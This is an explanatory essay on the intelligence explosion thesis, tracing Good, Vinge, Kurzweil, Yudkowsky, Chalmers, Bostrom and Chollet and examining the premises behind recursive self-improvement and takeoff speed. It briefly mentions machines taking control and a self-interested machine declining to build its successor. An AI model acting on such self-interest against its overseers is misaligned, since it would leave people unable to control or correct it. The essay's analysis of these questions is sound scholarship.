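# The intelligence explosion thesis: its assumptions, and how AI researchers and futurists frame it

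## Where the idea came from and what its terms mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence, in which each artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to build a more capable successor. Most later writers start from the version that the British statistician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.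 That condition is often left out. For example, organism.earth's page of quotations from Good stops just before it.

Good's claim is that people need to build only one machine that is better than they are at building machines. After that, the machines do the work and the improvements accumulate. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute his claim about what would follow once such a machine existed. The intelligence explosion takes up only a small part of the paper. Most of its fifty-odd pages concern how a brain might store and recall meaning, because Good thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, of thought, or of both.

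Good had set out the mechanics more fully three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the level of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant only that science would advance far faster than it ever had. He also saw ways the plan could fail. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not. In a note at the end of the essay, one of the volume's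 associate editors added that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial mind a very long time to solve.

Parts of the idea are older. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects the precursors, starting with the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control. The mathematician John von Neumann came closest to the idea in 1949, when he lectured on automata that build other automata. He argued that below a certain level of complexity, each machine can produce only machines simpler than itself, but above that level the process can become "explosive", with every machine producing others that are more complex and more capable. Good was already writing of an "explosion" through machine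 design in 1959.

### The word "singularity"

The popular name for this idea, "the singularity", has a separate history. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence account does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men used the word. Von Neumann had also thought about machines that build better machines, but Ulam's account does not connect that idea to the conversation.

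Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, did connect them. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes a 2001 interview in which he recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982. The entry's earliest printed example is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This mattered to his own work, because a novelist who believed it could no longer write a realistic story set more than a century ahead, unless a nuclear war held progress back.

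Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed the remark into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that progress will speed up when something more intelligent than humans drives it, and that this progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared the change to the arrival of humans among the animals, because people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intellect: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, links between people and computers close enough to make the user superhuman, and improvements to human biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

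Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge also described how the runaway might never start. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

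In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He does not mention machine intelligence in that definition. According to a summary in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), he bases his case on the trend that information technology develops exponentially and at a predictable rate. Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of twenty thousand years of technological advance instead of one hundred.

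Kurzweil restated the forecast in 2024 with the emphasis on a merger of people and machines. According to the publisher's summary, Penguin's *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. The summary also says that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and raise their own intelligence a millionfold, a step it labels "the Singularity". The review in Publishers Weekly, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes Kurzweil as saying that brain–computer interfaces will do this by adding layers of virtual neurons to the neocortex. On this timetable, superintelligent machines exist for years before the Singularity, whereas Vinge would have said that the Singularity had happened once they arrived. Kurzweil does not keep the two ideas strictly apart, however, and in *Reinventing humanity* he couples the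 merger with a "sudden explosion in machine intelligence".

### Three ideas under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided talk of the singularity into three schools in a short post on the institute's blog (Yudkowsky, 2007). He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called Kurzweil's school "accelerating change." Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its stronger claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

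Yudkowsky assigned Vinge to the event horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything new gadgets could produce. Its strong claim is that the future after such minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable. By analogy, a person would have to play chess as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

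The intelligence explosion is the school of thought that Good and Yudkowsky belong to. It holds that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop its growth.

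Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. Human engineers produced that curve, and if much faster minds take over the engineering, there is no reason for it to keep its old slope. The smooth extrapolation therefore conflicts with the claim of a sudden upswing. It also conflicts with the claim of unpredictability, since the forecaster is predicting what will happen in a world run by minds he cannot predict. Kurzweil's date of 2045 has the same problem, because he derives it from a trend that has to continue for some fifteen years after machines have overtaken people. The event horizon and the explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell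 this out, because predicting a rapid climb to the limits of physics means predicting what lies beyond the horizon.

The division classifies claims better than it classifies people. Vinge called the intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity, which puts him in Good's school as much as in his own. The strong claim about unpredictability goes too far, since a weak chess player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still confidently predict that Deep Blue will win. The division still matters for weighing evidence, because Good's argument could be sound even if all of Kurzweil's exponential trends levelled off, and a century of smooth exponential progress in computing would not show that it was.

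### Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives an intelligence explosion, and the singularity as the hypothesised end state of that process. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" strictly, for a system that improves its own capacity to improve. It adopts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a program gets better at its task while the procedure for improving it stays fixed, and the gains shrink over time. In the strong form, the procedure also gets better, so each round begins with a better improver. According to the paper, no system in use has convincingly reached the strong form.

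In a wider sense, the term covers any process in which AI helps make better AI, whether a system changes itself or builds a new one, and with or without human help. This sense suits Good's 1965 argument better, because his machine designs another machine rather than rewriting itself, and the argument does not require it to do so without human help.

The process is supposed to lead to superintelligence, which Yudkowsky briefly defines as minds "orders of magnitude more powerful than human", an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Vinge thought it important to ask how they would be more powerful. He called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman". He suspected that the strong kind would differ more profoundly, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time might still never arrive at a single human insight.

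### Four kinds of growth

Good's word "explosion" leaves the shape of the growth open, and much of the later dispute is about that shape. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the underlying process "cognitive reinvestment": intelligence goes into producing more intelligence, much as a firm puts its profits back into the business. A simple equation captures the effect:

rate of improvement = k × capability^r

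Here k is a constant that sets the pace, and the growth exponent, r, measures how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. If r is 0, capability doesn't affect the pace and growth is linear, meaning capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and capability rises by the same percentage every year. If r is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising and growth is singular, meaning capability in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Super-exponential growth is the broader term for any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, whether or not it is singular.

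| Kind of growth | Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
| Singular | r = 2, k = 1/5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |

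The singular row starts as the slowest of the four, and after four years it has only drawn level with the linear one. Its first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into five years. A low level of capability is therefore weak evidence of which kind of growth is under way; one has to know how the growth rate is changing. Nothing physical reaches infinity, so the infinite entry means that the equation must stop describing the world at some point before year five.

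Writers on the singularity have used these terms loosely. Vinge spoke of an "exponential runaway", but growth is super-exponential if each generation brings the same proportional gain and arrives sooner than the last. Kurzweil fairly complains that even sophisticated commentators take what he calls the "intuitive linear" view, projecting the current pace forward because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. But he also places the present near the "knee" of the curve, where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical. An exponential curve has no knee, because it grows at the same proportional rate everywhere, and the apparent corner moves when the vertical axis is rescaled. An exponential curve also never reaches infinity, so exponential growth alone cannot produce a singularity in the mathematical sense.

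Good's conclusion requires that a machine can design a better one, and that the gains are large and fast enough to count as an explosion. In his famous passage, he took the second condition for granted. Philosophers, including David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have since written out premises he left unstated, and the main question about the thesis is whether those premises hold. It is also not obvious why people who build AI and people who popularise its future have come to describe the prospect quite differently, given that Good published his argument in a technical series, *Advances in Computers*, and Vinge delivered his at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

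## The argument and the premises it leaves unstated

Good's argument takes up three sentences, and he left part of the reasoning for his readers to supply. In full it runs like this:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
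4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to every machine after that.
6. So machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's passage does not include steps 4 and 5, which extend the claim from one machine to an endless series of machines. The philosopher David Chalmers added them in *The Singularity* (2010), when he rebuilt the argument for an academic audience.

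Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Good compared his machine with any one person, however clever, but it takes a large team to build an AI system. A machine could be better at design than every member of the team and still achieve less than they do together, so it might be unable to design anything better than itself. Many copies of the machine working together might match the team. Otherwise the argument applies only once machines outperform the whole organisation that built them.

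### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that people will build human-level AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of that. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

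The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define the three levels. He also took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. On that reading the argument would be empty, because its conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. In the published paper, Chalmers defines the levels and counts as a defeater only something that keeps a system from using a capacity it has. So if machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, one of his premises is false.

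Chalmers bases his case for human-level AI on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce a person's behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will count as human-level AI. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, deny that an emulation would have a mind. Chalmers sets that dispute aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

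Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that even if intelligence had evolved on very few planets, anyone considering the question would be living on one of them, so our own existence is weak evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers thought this and other doubts serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

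Chalmers argues that the step from human-level AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Brain emulation may not be, because beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI relies on emulation, which does little by itself to reach AI+, so he has to add that emulations would help people find an extendible method.

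Superintelligence then comes from Good's loop. Chalmers starts with the first system that is more intelligent than its makers and calls its lead over them δ (delta). He assumes that each system in the series can create another that is ahead of it by at least δ, and enough steps of that size add up to superintelligence. This assumption rests on the proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the best machine they can build scores 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than they are, so by the thesis it can build one that scores 10% higher than their best machine, or 121. The next machine scores 133, and so on.

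The thesis only has to hold for one type of AI that people know how to build, and only until that type reaches superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an illustration, gains of 10% per generation would reach it in 49 generations.

### From better machines to runaway growth

Even if Good is right that each machine can design a better one, capability can rise forever without rising far, because the gains can shrink. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, capability grows about 117-fold in 50 generations. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, every machine is still better than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation, capability grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double.

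| Gain in each generation | Capability after 10 generations | Capability after 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times | 117 times | no ceiling |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | no ceiling, but very slow |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, and so on (half the previous gain) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | stays at about 1.21 times |

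Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, raised this objection in a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper. As Chalmers quotes him, the argument is unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of the series, in which a system counts as the next only if it beats its creator by at least δ, so the increases cannot shrink towards zero.

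Chalmers is right about the logic, but even with the definition, someone still has to show that AI systems will keep producing successors that are ahead by at least δ, and that again depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers accepts that his case may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the symposium's 26 commentaries focused on it.

McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs an extendible method only for the short step from human-level AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems will probably think of new methods as they go. He added that even if human thought is already close to the best possible, very fast and very numerous AI systems might do in a second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in five years. Such systems would owe their power to speed and numbers, which take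 hardware and electricity, whereas Good's loop was supposed to depend on better design.

To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers suggests that Alan Turing's capacity for design was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that one episode from the early days of computing cannot show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements.

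At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher offered Chalmers a parody that makes the weakness easier to see. Suppose we train a superteacher, someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since teachers can train other teachers, the superteacher could train even better ones, and education would explode, which few people would expect. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain probably imposes diminishing returns. Because the parody has the same form as Good's argument, Good's argument works only if AI design differs from teaching in a relevant way. It probably does, because an AI designer can change the machine's "brain", while a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have.

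### What could stop the process

Chalmers offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it names any one thing. This version requires a self-amplifying capacity, and his candidate is programming ability. A system with more of this capacity is proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Increasing the capacity must also increase something else that people care about, such as the ability to reason. If both conditions hold and nothing interferes, both abilities explode.

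This version allows for a narrow explosion, in which programs become extraordinarily good at writing programs without getting better at waging war or making peace. Chalmers leaves open how closely such abilities improve together. He finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

An explosion can therefore fail because no capacity amplifies itself, which he calls a structural obstacle, or because the capacity that does amplify itself doesn't increase any others of interest. The defeaters cover the remaining cases, in which an explosion is possible but doesn't happen. Some are situational, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational: people may decide against building AI+, governments may forbid it, or AI+ systems may conclude that creating a successor is not in their interest, as Good feared his selfish machine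 might.

Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he was not sure that anyone could prevent an explosion indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

In a footnote, Chalmers admits that the line between an obstacle and a defeater is blurred where resources are concerned. A brilliant AI designer with no spare chips to test its designs on could be described in two ways. One could say that it lacks the capacity to build a better system, which makes a premise false. One could equally say that it has the capacity but lacks the resources, which makes the shortage a defeater and leaves every premise true. On the second description, Chalmers could be right that superintelligence will come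 "absent defeaters" even if it never comes. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a serious objection to the intelligence explosion, that computing power would run short.

### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the dispute into an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance, as Thorstad explains the term, is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. These definitions make the equation true, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change. People supply the effort at first, but once the system supplies most of it, the effort grows as the system improves.

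Suppose that the system does all the work, its effort equals its intelligence, and its intelligence starts at 1. Suppose also that recalcitrance stays constant at 10, with time measured in years. Intelligence then grows exponentially at 10% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles about every seven years.

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, from 10 at the start to 20 when intelligence has doubled and 40 when it has doubled again, the greater difficulty cancels out the greater effort. The system then gains a tenth of a unit every year, so its intelligence grows only linearly even though it is improving itself. The first doubling takes ten years, the second twenty and the third forty.

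In this set-up, singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, would require recalcitrance to fall. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the doublings take five years, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and intelligence reaches infinity after ten years. In the equation with the growth exponent r, constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1, the rising case to r = 0 and the falling case to r = 2.

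*Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, lists his three scenarios for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom argued that a moderate or fast takeoff was highly likely. In his model, according to Thorstad, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at month 18. Intelligence cannot grow this way if recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, stays constant and effort only keeps pace with intelligence. Either effort has to grow faster than intelligence, for instance because success attracts more money and chips, or each improvement has to make the next one easier.

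### The unstated premises

Good's conclusion that a machine able to design a better machine would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on at least five premises that he does not defend in the passage.

1. Intelligence lies on one scale. If machines could gain at some tasks only by getting worse at others, there would be no series of steadily better machines. The choice of scale matters as well. Chalmers points out that a series which explodes on one measure will almost certainly fail to explode on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts as a single extra point. The scale therefore has to fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

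2. More intelligence brings more ability to build AI. Good made this true by definition when he required his machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. For a real system it is a matter of fact, and a machine could be far better than people at mathematics and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run.

3. The gains do not shrink too fast. Some shrinkage does no great harm: gains that fall to 5% and stay there still multiply capability more than eleven times in 50 generations. Gains that keep halving leave the series stuck almost where it began.

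4. Nothing outside the loop sets the pace. If each generation has to wait six months for new chips or for tests in the physical world, 50 generations take at least 25 years, however clever the designers become.

5. The loop can quicken, and the ceiling is far off. An improvement of 10% per generation is only 10% a year if the generation time, the time that one turn of the loop takes, stays at a year. And since physics sets some upper limit, there has to be a great deal of room between human intelligence and that limit. Chalmers thinks there is, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive near the top.

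Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. In this scenario, human-level AI systems design computer processors, and processing speed doubles with every two years of work as the machines experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. All the doublings after the first take two years together, so the whole series fits into four. If each new machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, in principle both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within those four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would cut the process short. He also stresses that either explosion could happen without the other, since machines might get faster without getting more intelligent.

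Faster generations can make up for some failures of the other premises. If each gain is 10% divided by the generation's number, capability takes over 600 generations to double, but that hardly matters if each generation takes half as long as the one before. If gains start at 10% and halve each generation, speed doesn't help, because even infinitely many generations would raise capability by only about 21% in total.

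### Strong and weak versions of the thesis

People who argue about the intelligence explosion often have different claims in mind. Thorstad describes the strong thesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, until the systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny. He notes that even exponential growth may be too slow to qualify, because at 2% a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad rejects the strong thesis, chiefly because he expects the growth to slow.

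A much weaker claim is that AI will speed up the improvement of AI for a time. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later turned to brain research, came close to conceding this while attacking the strong thesis. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that a computer that could design faster computers "might accelerate the rate of improvements for a while", but that computers can only get so big and so fast. The reply on the same page is that physical limits exist but leave room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. Both sides accept that there are limits, so pointing them out doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how high they are.

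Chalmers's conclusion lies between these two. He allows decades for each step after human-level AI, so steady improvement could produce superintelligence on his timetable without any runaway. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because human intelligence is already rising and would eventually reach that level anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. At that rate, they would rise 90 points in 300 years, far less than the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a person.

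The weak and strong theses require different evidence. If AI doubles the output of AI researchers, the loop exists and the weak thesis is at least partly right. But that doubling is little evidence about whether the next one will come sooner or later than the last, which is what the strong thesis is about.

None of these claims requires a single program that rewrites its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked out the theory of such a program, the Gödel machine, but Chalmers observed in 2012 that its implementation lagged far behind. A company whose staff and AI models jointly build the next model also forms a loop, provided that each model contributes more than the one before. Chalmers points out that a system far below human level in most respects could start the loop if it were good enough at improving AI. However, people who stay in the loop limit its speed. If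 researchers need a month to decide what to try next, a faster model can shorten the other steps but not that one.

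## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising

People usually picture an intelligence explosion as a curve of intelligence rising over time. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to plotting intelligence as a single quantity. If systems can't be ordered on one line from less to more intelligent, the curve must be showing growth in something other than intelligence.

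Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and success at some is little evidence of success at the rest. A chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and people cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. An examiner could still score systems on many tasks and combine the scores, but the ranking would depend on how the tasks were weighted, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no set of weights is the right one. Suppose one system scores 90 at mathematics and 30 at vision, while another scores 60 and 50. With equal weights, the first system wins by 60 to 55. If vision counts double, the second wins by about 53 to 50.

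Good's definition avoids this problem. His machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it ranks above them however those activities are weighted. But such a machine may never exist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep combining superhuman strengths with odd gaps, which they think is much more likely than a system that outdoes people at virtually everything. If they are right, AI could become enormously capable without meeting Good's definition, and proponents of the thesis would have to specify which abilities the self-improvement loop needs.

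### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a broader attack in a November 2017 essay. He lists it on his website as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, though its critics cited it as *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*.

His first claim was that intelligence is always specific to a situation. An octopus's brain is suited to being an octopus, and a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. He concluded that improving the brain alone achieves little, much as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase its output.

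Chollet also held that most human intelligence lies outside the skull, in language, books, mathematics and tools. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He argued that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than themselves, though civilisation might eventually do so. He expected future AI systems to be in the same position, contributing to the work but unable to design a more intelligent system alone.

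Finally, he argued that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Better robots build better robots, and empires use what they conquer to conquer more, but eventually another part of the system holds them back or a rival resists. He considered science the closest comparison to a self-improving AI and judged its progress to be linear, because physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. In an interview excerpted as AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that any problem-solving process can go faster, but he denied that this typically leads to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

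Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he examined whether Chollet had shown that an explosion won't happen, without trying to prove that one will.

Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign". Most of the problems in that average have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, the rule would do no better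 than always giving 50%. If coins are sometimes biased, its estimates approach the bias of any coin, while a rule that always gives 73% suits only coins with that bias. A person is more general still, and would notice a coin repeating heads, tails, tails, where the estimate from Laplace's rule would settle on one third.

The theorem doesn't rule out one system being more generally intelligent than another in the world as it is, and Yudkowsky is right about this. But he claims only an "informal ordering" between widely separated levels, which is much weaker than a numerical scale and gives no way to rank two systems with different strengths.

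Yudkowsky responds to the examples of the octopus and the isolated children by agreeing that any mind needs some experience, but he denies that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took three days to surpass everything human players had worked out. This shows that a system can overtake a body of human knowledge without growing up among the people who hold it. However, Go is an unusually easy case, because every game has a clear winner and a program can play as many games as its computers allow. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do science, but the philosopher Toby Ord thinks there may be one. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers can be verified, and that performance may level off where they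 can't.

Chollet also argued that if brains mattered most, people with extraordinary IQs would already be solving the great outstanding problems and taking over the world. Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Yudkowsky's answer is better. He argues that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them reveal little about what a very different mind could do. Similarly, the failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't. His argument undercuts Chollet's evidence for a limit on what intelligence can achieve, but it doesn't show how much more power a given increase in intelligence would bring.

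Yudkowsky answers the claim about civilisation with the example of chess. Deep Blue outplayed everyone despite centuries of collective human effort at the game. Garry Kasparov also won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that people combine their intelligence poorly because speech is a slow way to connect brains. Chollet is still partly right, because an AI running the loop alone would have to outdo a whole organisation and its tools, not just the cleverest person.

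Chollet went further and wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, and who have computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He thinks progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still be a lot. The figure is a guess, and it allows for Chollet's bottlenecks, since they would cancel 95% of the speed-up.

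Yudkowsky refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. He points out that world economic output has grown exponentially even though it depends on many inputs that could have held it back. He adds that feedback loops run at very different speeds, as in a nuclear explosion and an investor's savings, so the slow loops around us don't show that an AI's loop would be slow. But he "broadly" agrees that science has recently advanced at a linear pace. He blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified agent, but he doesn't defend that explanation in the reply. The strongest part of Chollet's essay is therefore the argument from bottlenecks, and the best evidence for it is the recent record of science.

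### Intelligence and accumulated technique

Chollet's point about civilisation is easier to assess if we separate a mind from what it has learned to use. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) use "intelligence" only for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. Human techne has improved considerably over historical time, although human intelligence has changed little. If skill at building AI is mostly techne, a more intelligent machine might be only slightly better at it. The second premise, that more intelligence brings more ability to build AI, would then be weaker than Good assumed.

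Jebari and Lundborg also observe that people differ more in techne than in intelligence. They infer that machines would probably overtake human techne over a prolonged period rather than in an explosion. This inference is weaker, because a wide spread of human ability shows how far machines have to go to get from the bottom to the top, but doesn't show how fast they will improve. Machines also have an advantage in techne because, as Yudkowsky remarks in his reply, every new human has to learn from scratch, whereas a computer can copy what another has learned. But copying only passes on techne that already exists, and a person or machine still has to acquire the rest.

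Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how much intelligence helps with that. He treats discovery as a matter of choosing which hypothesis to test. Given the same knowledge and the same computing budget, the more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass their tests more often. In the model, intelligence is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1, the probability that the system picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is productive, then

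chance of a productive choice = β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose 1% of hypotheses are productive. A system with β = 0.1 chooses a productive one 10.9% of the time, while a perfect system (β = 1) always does, so the perfect system advances about nine times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds tenfold, the ratio between the two values of β, however rare productive hypotheses become.

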